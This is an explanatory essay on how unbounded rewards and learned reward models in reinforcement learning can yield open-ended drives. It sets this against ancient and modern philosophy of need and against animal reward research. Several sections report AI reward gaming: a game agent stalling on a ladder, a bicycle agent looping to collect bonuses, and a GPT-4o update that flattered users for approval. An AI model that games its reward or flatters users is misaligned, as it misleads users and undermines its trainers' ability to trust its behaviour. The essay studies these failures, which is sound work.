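# Why learned reward signals can produce open-ended drives beyond the goals they were meant to track

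## Rewards, learned signals and drives

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a number, called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make behaviour followed by high rewards more likely. Designers choose the reward to track some good, much as an animal's liking for sweet food tracks nourishment. Often only a limited amount of that good is needed. A fed animal needs no more food for now, and a user who has a full answer needs no more answering. But the reward may have no such limit, so training on it might produce a system that keeps seeking more of something long after anyone benefits from it.

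### Reward, return and policy

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models, introduces the basic terms with a thermostat. At each step, the thermostat reads the room temperature and turns the heater on or off. It gets a reward of 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. It acts at random at first, but over many attempts it learns a sensible rule, such as heating whenever the room is below 70°F. The rule that determines what the system does based on what it observes is its policy. In a language model, the policy is the network itself, which gives a probability to every possible next piece of text.

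One complete attempt is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is the return. Training aims at a high return, so a step that earns nothing can still be worth taking. Designers often make later rewards count for less by multiplying each one by a further factor of γ, a number between 0 and 1 called the discount factor:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Limiting the reward at each step does not by itself limit the return, and even a limited return may keep increasing with every good step. The thermostat's reward is at most 1 per step, and heating the room past 70 degrees adds nothing to it. Without discounting, the return still grows for as long as the episode lasts. With γ at 0.9, the return can never exceed 10, but each additional good step still adds a little.

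Chatbot training is usually simpler. In the standard arrangement that Lambert describes, one prompt and one answer make up the whole episode, the answer gets a single score at the end, and there is no discounting. Reward and return are then the same number. (Tasks with many turns bring the longer picture back.)

How does a score change a network? A network's behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, its weights, and the common methods all change them by some version of this rule:

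$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; (R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt})$$

Here θ is the weights and π is the policy they produce. The last factor is the direction to move the weights to make this particular answer more likely. R is the reward and b is a baseline. Several popular methods set b to the average score of a group of answers the model wrote to the same prompt. Suppose four answers score 2, 3, 3 and 4. The average is 3, so the update makes the last answer more likely and the first less likely, and the middle two have no effect. Adding 100 to every score would not change the update. If all four answers get the same score, high or low, there is no update.

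The rule therefore sets no level of R that counts as good enough. Learning from a prompt stops when the responses to it all get the same score. The rule also doesn't require the network to represent the reward or aim at it. The reward scales an update to the network's weights, and whether trained policies come to pursue it is a question that needs separate evidence.

Developers commonly restrain the policy with a penalty that grows as it drifts away from the model they started with, though Lambert notes that many recent training runs for reasoning tasks leave this out. With the penalty, a policy that drifts further to reach a higher score is penalized more, but a higher score is still better, other things equal.

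### Why the reward is usually a stand-in

The designer of a program that plays a board game can specify exactly what matters. Van Roy (2025) points out in *Reward Learning*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, that in chess it is enough to give a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position. Keeping the queen earns nothing in itself, because she matters only so far as she helps to win. It is harder to specify a reward for answering a stranger's question usefully, because there may be infinitely many situations to cover and nobody can list what each is worth. Designers therefore reward a proxy, something they can measure in place of the good they care about. For chatbots, Lambert writes, the whole method rests on the hope that what paid raters prefer in a controlled setting resembles what users will want later.

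One way proxies fail bears directly on limits. People who judge an unfinished course of action tend to give credit for promising positions. Van Roy treats this as confusing reward with value, which is the return expected from a position onwards. A toy example with three states shows how much damage this can do. A system waits in a common state, which earns 0. From there it can move to a stepping stone, which earns −1 per step, and then to a goal with a large reward, after which the long wait begins again.

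If the goal is worth 20 and the wait averages a hundred steps, going round the loop earns about 0.19 a step. Suppose the designer then gives the stepping stone a reward of 1 instead of −1 because of where it leads. Under this proxy reward, going round the loop earns about 0.21 a step, while sitting on the stone earns 1. The best policy for the proxy is therefore to sit there for ever, which earns a true reward of −1 a step, the worst possible result. This happens because the proxy rewards every step spent on the stone, although the stone was only worth visiting once on the way to the goal.

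The example assumes a policy that fully maximises the proxy over the long run, which real training may never produce. But something similar has happened in practice. Van Roy recounts a 2017 experiment by Christiano and colleagues in which people compared short clips of play from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to climb a ladder to get to a key. The researchers fitted a reward function to those comparisons and trained a policy on it. The policy climbed to the top of the ladder and stalled there.

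### How a reward model is fitted to comparisons

For language models, the usual proxy is the output of a reward model, a second network that scores answers. It is trained on comparisons because people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. In their example, taken from a public dataset, someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and suggested checking a current source. The rater preferred the second answer, and that preference is all the reward model learns from the pair.

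To turn such choices into scores, developers assume that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

When A and its alternative have equal scores, raters are equally likely to choose either. If A scores 1 point higher, they choose it about 73 per cent of the time, and if it scores 3 points higher, about 95 per cent. Developers typically take a language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and adjust the model until the score gaps fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

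Only the gaps between scores have meaning in this model. Adding the same amount to every score leaves every prediction unchanged, so the comparisons fix no absolute level, as Liu and colleagues stress. No score marks a question as fully answered. The scale also has no top, since scores can be any real number. If every rater prefers A to B, a wider gap always fits slightly better than a narrower one. If three raters in four prefer A, the best-fitting gap is finite, at about 1.1. But that fixes only the distance between those two answers. A third answer can beat A by the same margin, and a fourth can beat the third.

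In the standard format, raters pick the better of two answers, so when both are complete they have to choose based on something else, such as tone or length. If raters could instead call two complete answers a tie, and did so consistently, they could indicate that both were good enough, and the fitted score would level off among complete answers.

Even when the scale is unbounded, a fixed reward model has a highest possible score if answers have a maximum length. But nobody set that score at the point where the user has what they came for, and a policy in training is unlikely to reach it, so in practice a higher score is nearly always possible.

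### An assistant trained on approval

Developers who want an assistant to be useful can't measure usefulness directly, so they might collect approval ratings from users, fit a reward model to those ratings and train the assistant on the reward model's scores. If a user asks how many grams there are in an ounce, the answer "about 28" fully achieves the goal the scores were meant to track, because the user now knows what they wanted to know.

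Even when an answer completely settles a question, its approval score can always be higher. The answer could be warmer, compliment the user on a good question, add a table of other conversions, or sound more certain than it needs to. Some users will rate some of these versions higher, and a reward model that has learned from their ratings will score such versions above the plain answer.

A real example is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which turned out to flatter users. Lambert cites a user who wrote of feeling like both "god" and a "prophet" and received a reply congratulating them on something "incredibly powerful". According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the flattery to too much focus on short-term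 feedback. In the later post, OpenAI also said it believed the update's changes had together weakened the influence of its main reward signal (quoted in Willison, 2025).

The case is decent evidence that approval and usefulness can diverge when approval feeds into training. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the thumbs data, because OpenAI's early assessment attributed the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. It also does not show whether the model had any lasting tendency to seek approval, since a model that had merely picked up the habit of agreeing with people would have produced the same conversations.

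### Drives, and where a limit can be missing

A drive is a lasting disposition to bring something about across many situations. In this sense, a chess program has a drive to win because it works towards a won position from any point in the game, whether or not it feels anything. An assistant that opens every reply with a compliment has a habit. Suppose instead that it compliments one user, writes at length for another who likes length, and plays down its doubts with a third who dislikes them. If its methods keep changing but the result is always higher approval, it is better described as having a drive towards approval.

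A drive is open-ended when no attainable level is enough. At every level the system reaches, it still prefers more, and it pursues more if that doesn't take too much effort. An open-ended drive therefore may not show in behavior. An assistant that stops at "about 28" may be satisfied, or it may have had no easy way to get a better rating on that question, so stopping there doesn't show whether its drive is open-ended.

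With these terms in hand, the limit can be missing in three places, which are easy to run together.

The reward function is the rule that assigns numerical rewards during training. It has no limit if a higher reward is always possible, as with the scores of a reward model fitted to comparisons, or if the total reward can grow forever, as with the undiscounted thermostat.

The learned estimate of value is the learner's acquired prediction of future reward. An animal's learned liking for a cue that usually comes before food is one example. Another is the extra network that some training methods use to predict the final score of an unfinished answer. Such an estimate can lose a limit that the reward had if it assigns value to a means but doesn't reflect the point at which that means stops being valuable. A reward model belongs to both categories, because it is a learned estimate of what raters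 prefer and developers then use it as the reward function for the assistant.

The last of the three, and the only one that is itself a drive, is what the trained policy pursues. After training, the assistant can keep answering questions without receiving any reward. If it still pursues something, that pursuit comes from its weights and its current situation.

A reward, the signal learned from it, and the drive that results can differ in whether they have an upper limit. Thumbs-up rewards are capped at one per answer, but training on them could still produce an assistant that prolongs conversations to collect more. Developers could also train an assistant on scores with no upper limit and get one that answers clearly and stops, because such answers scored above average during training. An unbounded approval score therefore doesn't by itself show that an assistant will seek approval without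 limit. Researchers need to find out when the lack of a limit carries over from the reward to the learned estimate, and from either of them to what the policy pursues.

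## Needs, satiable desires and appetites without limit

Ancient Greek philosophers asked why some desires end and others don't. Their main example was money. People want it for what it buys, yet many keep accumulating it long after they have bought everything they have a use for.

### Aristotle and Epicurus on limits

In *Politics*, written about 350 BC, Aristotle starts from the running of a household. He defines riches as a collection of the instruments a household uses, such as food, clothes and tools. No craft needs an unlimited number of instruments. A weaver with one loom, for instance, has no use for a thousand shuttles. He argues that the property a good life requires is therefore limited too, and he quotes the poet Solon's claim that riches have no fixed bound in order to reject it.

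The owner of a shoe can wear it or trade it, and Aristotle thinks people first traded because some had too much of a thing and others too little. They stopped trading when they had enough. But necessities are hard to carry over long distances, so people began to use coin, which led to a kind of trade that aims at more coin and has no limit. Aristotle compares this with medicine. A doctor pursues health without limit but uses only as much medicine as health calls for, because "the end is always the limit" of the means. A household uses money as the doctor uses medicine, but the trader pursues it as the doctor pursues health, with no further purpose to settle how much is enough. Aristotle recalls the fable of Midas, who could have starved despite his wealth because his food turned to gold.

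Approval scores for an AI assistant are in much the same position as the trader's coin.

Aristotle gives two explanations for why people pursue money without limit. The first is that householders and traders use the same coins, so people confuse the two aims and come to think that a household exists to increase its money, treating a means as an end. The second is that some people want unlimited bodily enjoyment, and so want unlimited means of getting it. These people are not confused about money, since they still value it only for what it buys. They could agree that coins are worthless in themselves and still pursue them as before.

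Epicurus holds in *Principal Doctrines* that bodily pleasure is itself limited and stops growing once the pain of want has gone. After that it can only vary, so a person who has eaten enough may enjoy a different dish but gets no more pleasure than before. He sorts desires into those that are natural and necessary, those that are natural but unnecessary, and those that are neither and come from "illusory opinion". On this scheme, a hungry person's desire for plain food would be natural and necessary, a desire for a banquet would be natural but unnecessary, and a wish for boundless wealth would be neither. Epicurus says in the fifteenth doctrine that natural wealth is easy to get, but the wealth of "vain fancies" ("groundless opinion" in another translation) "recedes to an infinite distance".

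In the thirtieth doctrine, Epicurus adds that people intensely pursue some natural desires that cause no pain when unmet. He blames this on the person's beliefs, not on the nature of the desire. The same banquet could therefore attract one guest who would happily go without it and another who can't bear to miss it. Whether a want has a limit depends on how a person wants the thing, so it can't be determined from the object alone.

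Aristotle and Epicurus disagree about whether an end can be pursued without limit. Aristotle sees nothing wrong with a doctor pursuing health without limit, and he thinks every art pursues its own end in that way. Epicurus thinks that even pleasure, which he regards as the aim of life, has a maximum that people can reach. The example of medicine makes Aristotle's view persuasive, and if he is right, a desire without limit isn't always a sign that something has gone wrong.

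### Needs and harm

Epicurus counts a desire as unnecessary if going without its object causes no pain. Many modern philosophers define needs similarly, but in terms of harm rather than pain, so a person can need something without feeling the lack of it or wanting it. For example, a sick person who refuses medicine still needs it.

Harry Frankfurt, in *Necessity and desire* (1984), asked why a claim of need tends to carry more moral weight than a claim of desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy*, he separated three cases. Someone may need a thing only to satisfy a desire he could give up, as a collector needs one more stamp. He may need it to satisfy a desire he can't get rid of, such as an addiction. Or he may need it regardless of what he desires, as a sick person needs medicine. Frankfurt thought that going without harms only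 the addict and the patient, so only they have the stronger claim. He also warned against making too much of this, since it can be sensible to give up something one badly needs for something one merely wants.

David Wiggins, in *Claims of Need* (1987), distinguished needing something for a purpose, as an arsonist needs a match, from needing it to avoid harm. Colton's *To Have a Need* (2023) reconstructs Wiggins's definition in terms of possible futures. Roughly, a person needs something if they have it in every realistic future in which they come to no harm. Colton objects that this leaves out ordinary needs. Someone stranded in a desert at sunset in shorts and a T-shirt needs warm clothes and a large campfire, and would probably agree that they need a dune buggy to drive to safety. But each of these saves them in only some of the futures in which they survive unharmed, so none is present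 in all of them. By Wiggins's definition, the person needs only something very general, such as a way to keep warm or get out.

Colton's alternative compares how the person's life would go with the thing and without it. The thing counts as a need only if it would bring their life closer to a certain quality, which Colton tentatively sets at going well in the everyday sense. A toothbrush or a friend can pass this test, but a holiday home can't if the person's life is already going well. So the concept of need includes a limit on the quality of life that needs serve, but reaching that quality may take a very large amount of food, money or medicine.

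### Five ways of valuing an amount

To make "enough" exact, let x be the amount of something that a person has, and let 2 units be the amount that would do. The value of having x could then take any of these forms, among others:

| Value of having x | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 10 | Gain from 10 to 11 | Ceiling on value | Point of enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(x, 2) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 units |
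| −(x − 2)² | −1 | 0 | −64 | −17 | 0 | 2 units |
| 1 − e⁻ˣ | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.99995 | about 0.00003 | 1, never reached | none |
| ln x | 0 | 0.69 | 2.30 | about 0.095 | none | none |
| x | 1 | 2 | 10 | 1 | none | none |

The formulas min(x, 2) and −(x − 2)², where x is the number of units someone has, describe satiable desires. With min(x, 2), value rises up to 2 units and then stays level, so a third unit makes no difference. With −(x − 2)², a third unit lowers the value, and someone with 10 units would want to get rid of 8 of them.

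A desire can be bounded without being satiable. Suppose the value of x units is 1 − e⁻ˣ. This value can never exceed 1, and at 10 units it is already about 0.99995. But the eleventh unit still adds about 0.00003, the twelfth adds less, and no amount brings the value to 1. A ceiling on value therefore does not guarantee that whoever pursues it will stop.

A desire can still have no upper limit when its returns diminish. If the value of x units is ln x, the natural logarithm of x, each doubling adds about 0.69, whether from 1 unit to 2 or from one million to two million. Each unit adds less than the one before, but with enough units the total value exceeds any given level.

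More is always better under 1 − e⁻ˣ, ln x and x. Three people who valued something in these three ways would all take everything on offer if more were free and certain. Their choices would differ only when getting more meant giving something up or taking a risk.

Suppose a person gives up 0.1 in value for each unit they get. Someone who values x units at min(x, 2) stops at 2 units. With 1 − e⁻ˣ they stop at about 2.3, with ln x at 10, and with x they never stop. If they give up only 0.001 per unit, the stopping point stays at 2 for min(x, 2) but rises to about 6.9 for 1 − e⁻ˣ and to 1,000 for ln x. Someone with logarithmic wants can look moderate for years and start hoarding when the thing becomes easy to get. Stopping is therefore good evidence of a point beyond which more adds no value only if the person could have had more by giving up almost nothing.

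A ceiling on value does affect which gambles a person accepts. Suppose someone has 10 units, chooses whatever has the highest average value, and can stake everything on a fair coin toss that leaves them with 1 unit if they lose and a larger prize if they win. If they value x units at x, they accept when the prize is above 19 units, and if they value x units at ln x, they accept when it is above 100. If they value x units at 1 − e⁻ˣ, they refuse however large the prize is. Keeping the 10 units has a value of 0.99995, while the toss gives an even chance of 0.63 or just under 1, which averages less than 0.82. The person would still like more, but the ceiling removes the temptation to risk a great deal for it.

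### Oxygen, food, money, acclaim, knowledge and suffering

Oxygen comes closest to fitting the formula −(x − 2)². Too little kills a person within minutes, too much at high pressure is poisonous, and in between an extra breath adds nothing. People need oxygen constantly, but most go through the day without consciously wanting it.

Food works similarly over a single evening. Hunger depends on how much a person has eaten recently, and an attainable amount of food ends it each time. Someone may eat eighty thousand meals over a lifetime without reaching a total after which they want no more, but a desire that keeps coming back is still satiable if the person can get enough each time.

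A full larder kept against famine serves a different need, for safety. Colton argues that people need protection even from dangers that may never strike. A person needs to stay away from a bomb that has a 70 per cent chance of going off, even though going near it might turn out fine. If each further precaution removes part of the remaining danger, the value of precautions has roughly the shape of 1 − e⁻ˣ, which approaches perfect safety but never reaches it. A real need can therefore have no point at which it is fully met. Something similar could happen in training. A system that gets a reward of 1 for completing a task and 0 otherwise can't earn more than 1, but one more check may always make success slightly more likely.

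The desire for money can take almost any of these forms, depending on what the person wants it for. A tenant who wants enough to pay this month's rent has both a need and a satiable desire, while someone who always wants more money than they have has an open-ended desire.

The desire for acclaim is just as varied. Epicurus suggests that people first sought fame to be safe from others, and that those who became famous but stayed in danger had missed what they were after. Fame sought for protection is worth having only until it makes a person safe. Recognition may also be a need in its own right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Braybrooke included social acceptance and recognition in his 1987 list of basic needs, and a few friends and colleagues might provide enough of both. The wish to be more admired than anyone else is harder to classify. At any moment some amount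 of admiration would satisfy it, but that amount rises whenever a rival does well, so a person who has enough could later have too little without losing any.

An answer can settle a single question for good, such as how many grams are in an ounce, but scientists' curiosity tends to grow with each answer, and most people think better of them for it. Few scientists would agree with Epicurus, who seems to have thought that natural science as a whole could be settled like a single question. He says that people would have no need to study it if the heavens, death and the limits of pain and desire did not trouble them. A desire like the scientists' curiosity can also reasonably outrank a need. The philosopher James Griffin imagined scholars who must choose between a library extension and exercise equipment for their health. Only the equipment meets a need, but the scholars care more about the library,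 and Griffin thought it would be odd to say that anyone had a duty to give them the equipment instead.

Relieving other people's suffering would in theory end when nobody suffered any more. The value of relief could then have the form min(x, c), where x is the amount of suffering relieved and c is all the suffering there is. But no one person can get anywhere near c. More relief is better at every level they can reach, so their desire to provide it is open-ended. This desire is admirable, and few people would want a doctor to lose interest after the tenth patient of the day, but it can still do damage. Critics of need-based ethics worry that the world's unmet needs would overwhelm anyone who felt bound to meet them all, and a doctor who never goes home will eventually be too tired to treat people well.

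### When needs grow

Needs can rise over time, so they can superficially resemble an appetite without limit. The political philosopher David Miller holds that people need whatever they must have to live a minimally decent life in their own society. Food is a need everywhere. Literacy is a need in any technologically advanced society, but being unable to read does little harm where nobody writes. Many people now regard refrigerators and internet access, once luxuries, as needs. Needs can also change much faster. Colton had no need to attend a friend's wedding while the marriage was unlikely, needs to attend now that the friend has set a date, and will stop needing to if the couple call it off.

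In the table's terms, a growing need has the value min(x, c), where c rises over time. A person whose c rises from 2 to 5 over ten years ends up wanting more, but at any given time they stop at c, whereas a person with the value x never stops. An observer would have to hold their circumstances fixed and see whether the pursuit ends to tell the two apart.

Medicine is a hard case because pursuing health moves the point at which the need for care would be satisfied. Research keeps producing new treatments that prolong or improve life, so a health service could always do more, even if no patient were greedy. For this reason the Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes healthcare needs as, at least on the face of it, insatiable in principle.

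Needs and satiable desires can therefore each occur without the other. A child may need vegetables and not want them. Someone may want to see a particular film and lose that desire after one viewing, without ever having needed to see it. A population can also have medical needs that no attainable amount of treatment would fully meet.

### Whether the line is only a moral preference

A sceptic could say that the contrast between natural and unlimited wants only expresses moral disapproval. Aristotle says that people rightly censure trade for profit, and he calls lending at interest the most unnatural way of getting wealth. But earlier in the same book he argues that some people are slaves by nature, and that war against them is naturally just if they refuse to submit. His idea of what is natural is therefore not a safe guide to which wants are healthy. Epicurus attributes unlimited wants to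 illusion, but a person who wants fame and knows that no amount will ever be enough doesn't seem to be under any illusion.

Other sceptics question the idea of need. They argue that refrigerators turned from wants into needs within a lifetime, so a need may be only a desire that society has come to expect people to satisfy. Brian Barry argued in 1965 that "she needs a hat" always leaves out a purpose, such as avoiding sunburn, and that only the purpose matters.

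One fair reply, from McLeod (2014) in *Absolute Biological Needs*, is that some needs don't depend on anyone's goals or purposes. A plant needs light, though it has no plans and no society expects anything on its behalf. Differences between societies also don't show that needs are mere convention. People in the Arctic and people in malarial regions require different things to stay healthy, but both need protection from local hazards. Soper, in *A Theory of Human Need*, an essay on the book of the same title by Len Doyal and Ian Gough, observes that relativists object mainly to exact accounts of what avoiding serious harm requires, rather than to the claim that everyone needs to avoid it.

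Still, someone has to decide how good a person's life must be for their needs to count as met. Elizabeth Anscombe's standard was flourishing, Miller's is a minimally decent life, and Colton's is between the two. Biological facts don't determine which standard is right, so the sceptic is right that drawing the line between needs and mere wants requires a value judgement.

The distinction between satiable and open-ended desires is more objective. Whether there is an attainable amount after which someone no longer prefers more is a question of fact about that person, and an admirer of the trader should reach the same answer as Aristotle. The question can be hard to answer, partly because an observer may mistake what the person desires. A farmer who keeps buying land might seem to want it without limit, when she actually wants one farm for each of her four children and will stop at four. Approval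 and disapproval matter only to the separate question of whether an open-ended desire is bad to have, which depends on what the person is pursuing and whom the pursuit harms.

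## How bodily needs set a limit to reward

Food is much more rewarding to a hungry animal than to a full one, so the state of the body seems to affect how much reward a meal brings. The psychologist Clark Hull built his drive-reduction theory on this idea in 1943. He held that a lack of food or water puts an animal into a state of drive, and that outcomes are rewarding when they reduce the drive. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, expressed this idea mathematically and combined it with reinforcement learning. Under their definition of reward, the total reward an animal can collect is limited.

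### Reward as a fall in the drive level

The model starts from the quantities a body regulates, such as glucose, water and temperature. Their current values are the animal's internal state, and the values at which the body works best are its set point. Keramati and Gutkin call the distance between the two the drive. "Drive level" is a clearer name, because this distance changes from hour to hour and "drive" can also mean a lasting disposition.

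Suppose an animal's energy store has a set point of 10 units and now holds 6. Its drive level is 4. A meal of 3 units brings the store to 9 and the drive level down to 1, and the reward is the size of the fall, which is 3. A second meal of the same size brings the store to 12. That is 2 units too high, so the drive level goes up from 1 to 2 and the reward is −1. In symbols, with H for the internal state and D for the drive level:

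$$r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})$$

When there are several regulated quantities, the model combines their distances from the set point:

$$D(H) = \Big(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^n\Big)^{1/m}$$

h* is the set point for a quantity, and n and m control how fast the drive level rises as the body moves away from it. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive level for a single quantity is the square of its distance from the set point. A snack of 1 unit then gives a reward of 7 to an animal that is 4 units short of energy (16 − 9), but only 3 to one that is 2 units short (4 − 1). If the second animal is also 4 units short of water, the same snack gives it a reward of about 0.46, because thirst accounts for most of its drive level.

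Animals behave roughly like this. Rats work harder for food when they are hungrier, hunger suppresses sexual behaviour, and a shortage of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus. But Keramati and Gutkin chose the range of n and m that produces such patterns, so the agreement only weakly supports their model. A better test would be their prediction that a large enough portion is punishing because it overshoots the set point. In earlier models that multiplied reward by hunger, a bigger portion always brought more reward.

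Treating the quantities separately also avoids a problem with Hull's version, in which every need feeds one general drive and so one need can stand in for another. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* (Burton and Balleine, 2022) reports that early experiments partly supported this idea. Animals that had learned a response while hungry kept performing it when they were thirsty instead, or even when they received mild foot shocks, but the substitution worked only up to a point.

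### Why the total can't exceed the starting drive level

The limit appears when the rewards are added up without discounting. Over N steps, the return is

$$(D_0 - D_1) + (D_1 - D_2) + \dots + (D_{N-1} - D_N) = D_0 - D_N$$

Each drive level between the first and the last appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so these terms cancel (a telescoping sum), and the return equals the first drive level minus the last. Since drive is a distance and can't be negative, the return can't exceed D₀, the starting drive level.

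For example, an animal with a drive level of 4 might eat, which lowers the level to 1 and gives a reward of +3. Over the next few hours the level climbs back to 4, which gives a reward of −3. The animal eats again and gets another +3. Its total reward is then 3, the starting level of 4 minus the final level of 1, and the total is still 3 after a thousand such meals.

Now suppose that relief from hunger adds reward but the return of hunger subtracts none. Each meal adds 3, so a thousand meals bring 3,000, and the total can grow for as long as the animal lives. The animal would also gain by getting hungrier. If it waited until its drive level reached 9 before eating, the next meal would bring 8. The body, the food and the set point are the same as before, so the limit comes from how reward is counted, not from the need alone.

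In Keramati and Gutkin's model, an animal that stays at its set point earns a reward of 0 at every step, because it has no deviation left to reduce. Lambert's thermostat also has a set point, but it earns a reward for every step it spends there, so its undiscounted return has no upper limit.

A similar result holds for artificial learners. Designers sometimes add a bonus for progress towards a goal. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that such a bonus leaves the best policy unchanged if each state has a fixed value and the bonus equals the difference between the values of the states before and after a move. Moving back then loses as much reward as moving forward gained. They traced some well-known bugs to bonuses that lack this form. In one early case, a program learning to ride a bicycle towards a goal rode in a loop instead and kept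 collecting its bonus.

An undiscounted total has an odd consequence for animals. It depends only on where the animal starts and ends, so one that nearly starves and then recovers does as well as one that stays comfortable throughout. Keramati and Gutkin argue that this is a reason for animals to discount later rewards. For a path that ends at the set point, they show that

$$\sum_t \gamma^t r_t = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_t \gamma^t D_{t+1}$$

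The last term adds up all the drive levels along the way, so an animal that maximises its discounted reward also minimises its discounted time away from the set point. With γ at 0.9, an animal whose drive goes from 4 to 1, back to 4 and down to 1 gets a total reward of 3 − 2.7 + 2.43 = 2.73, while one whose drive goes from 4 to 1 and stays there gets 3. Without discounting, both would get 3. The total still cannot exceed D₀, because the last term can only lower it. An animal that could get to its set point at once and stay there would collect the full D₀ and have no more reward to gain.

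These conclusions follow from how the model defines reward, and brains may not compute reward this way. The doubtful part is the assumption that rising need subtracts from reward. Some evidence for it comes from a 1980 experiment by Mansfield and Cunningham, which Keramati and Gutkin use to illustrate their model. Rats got a daily injection of alcohol after a distinctive signal. The alcohol lowered their body temperature at first, but over eight days this effect disappeared. When the signal came without alcohol on the ninth day, the rats' temperature rose above normal, which indicates that they had learned to warm up in advance.

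If rising need counts as a punishment, a rat benefits from preventing the chill. A rat that gained only from relief would do better to get cold and then warm up. But the early warming could also be a reflex that the signal has come to trigger, without any calculation of reward. Keramati and Gutkin predict that animals could also learn an arbitrary action to prevent the chill, such as pressing a lever for warmth after a signal that cold is coming. Such an action would be harder to explain as a reflex.

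### When taste stands in for nourishment

Food takes a long time to digest, yet dopamine neurons, the brain cells most closely associated with learning from reward, respond to unexpected food immediately. Keramati and Gutkin therefore assume that the brain estimates what food will do for the body from its taste and smell, and computes the reward from the estimate:

$$r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_t + \hat{K}_t)$$

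K̂ is the expected effect on the internal state. The state itself changes by the true effect, K.

A 1969 experiment by David McFarland separated the effect of tasting water from the effect of water reaching the body. He trained thirsty animals to peck a green key for water. Then he disconnected it and gave them a yellow key, which delivered water to the mouth for one group and straight to the stomach through a tube for the other. Animals that could taste the water pecked the yellow key more and more, and then stopped. The other group never took up pecking it, although each peck would have brought them just as much water. In further tests, animals that got water by both routes stopped after the same total amount, whatever share of it they had tasted. So the animals learned to peck because they tasted the water, but stopped because of how much had reached their bodies.

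This arrangement keeps the limit as long as the estimate is right on average. It can be wrong for saccharin, which tastes sweet but has no calories. Suppose an animal's drive level is 4 and the taste of saccharin leads it to expect a fall of 3. It gets a reward of 3, but its drive level stays at 4, so the next mouthful brings another 3 and the rewards no longer cancel.

Experience can correct such a mistake, and it also seems to give tastes much of their value. Burton and Balleine describe experiments in which rats tasted something while nutrients went directly into the stomach, the gut or a vein. These rats later sought out that taste more than rats that had received the taste and the nutrients separately. Even the connection between hunger and food is partly learned. Young rats ate too little the first time they went without food, and learned to make up the shortage only with practice.

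Very rich foods may weaken the limit in another way. To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a fixed bonus for palatability, p, which doesn't depend on need:

$$r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_t + K_t) + p$$

If the drive level is the square of the distance from the set point, the taste bonus p affects eating as if the set point had risen by p/2K, where K is the nourishment in each mouthful. With K = 1 and p = 4, the rise is 2 units. An animal at its original set point gets a reward of 3 from the next mouthful and 1 from the one after. A third would bring −1, so the animal stops 2 units above the set point. In simulations, deprived animals settled at the set point when given ordinary food and above it when given equally nourishing but tastier food. The bonus was a hypothesis, and the simulations show only that it would be enough to produce overeating.

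The total reward in this example has no limit, even though the animal's appetite does. If the animal burns 1 unit of energy after each mouthful and then eats to replace it, each round returns its energy store to the same level and adds 4 points to the total. The total can therefore grow for ever while the store stays about 2 units too high. The animal still stops eating at a definite level because overshooting is still penalized.

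### Electrical self-stimulation

If K is zero, meaning that an action is rewarding but doesn't change the internal state, the bonus formula gives no stopping point. Electrical stimulation of the brain comes close to this. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), James Olds discovered its rewarding effect while giving brief shocks by hand to a rat with an electrode in its brain. The rat kept returning to the part of an open field where it had received the last shock.

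Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, let rats press a lever to send electric current into their own brains. For three hours each press delivered current, and for half an hour presses did nothing (NeuWrite West, *Olds & Milner, 1954*). Rats with electrodes in the septal area, near the middle of the brain, pressed much more when the current was on. Olds and Milner described the current's control over behaviour as "possibly exceeding that exercised by any other reward" in earlier animal experiments. At some other sites the current made no difference, and at others the rats avoided it.

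*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reports that rats that got nothing for pressing a lever settled at five presses an hour or fewer. Those with electrodes at the back of the hypothalamus, a region that helps to regulate hunger and thirst, often pressed about 5,000 times an hour. One rat with an electrode further forward in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, then resumed at the same rate. In another test, rats had to cross an electrified grid to reach the next lever. Well-fed rats tolerated more painful shocks for brain stimulation than rats that had gone 24 hours without food did for a meal.

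With electrodes in parts of the forebrain, though, the rats seemed to have had enough after a while. One rat that pressed 1,000 times in each daily one-hour session pressed only 1,000 times in total when it had access for 24 hours. The claim that rats never tire of brain stimulation is therefore true, at most, of particular sites, chiefly in the hypothalamus, and even there the rats had to sleep.

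Olds thought the current excited cells that normally respond to rewards such as food and sex. His best evidence was that bodily needs still affected how often rats pressed for it. At one site, a rat pressed three times as often when it was hungry, though only at one strength of current. At another, a castrated rat stopped pressing as its testosterone fell and started again after testosterone injections. Male hormones tended to reduce pressing at sites where hunger increased it, as one would expect if different sites served different needs.

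These results count against the simplest account, that stimulation bypasses the body's needs entirely. A need could make stimulation more attractive, but at the hypothalamic sites pressing for it didn't satisfy the need, so a hungry rat that pressed all day would still be hungry.

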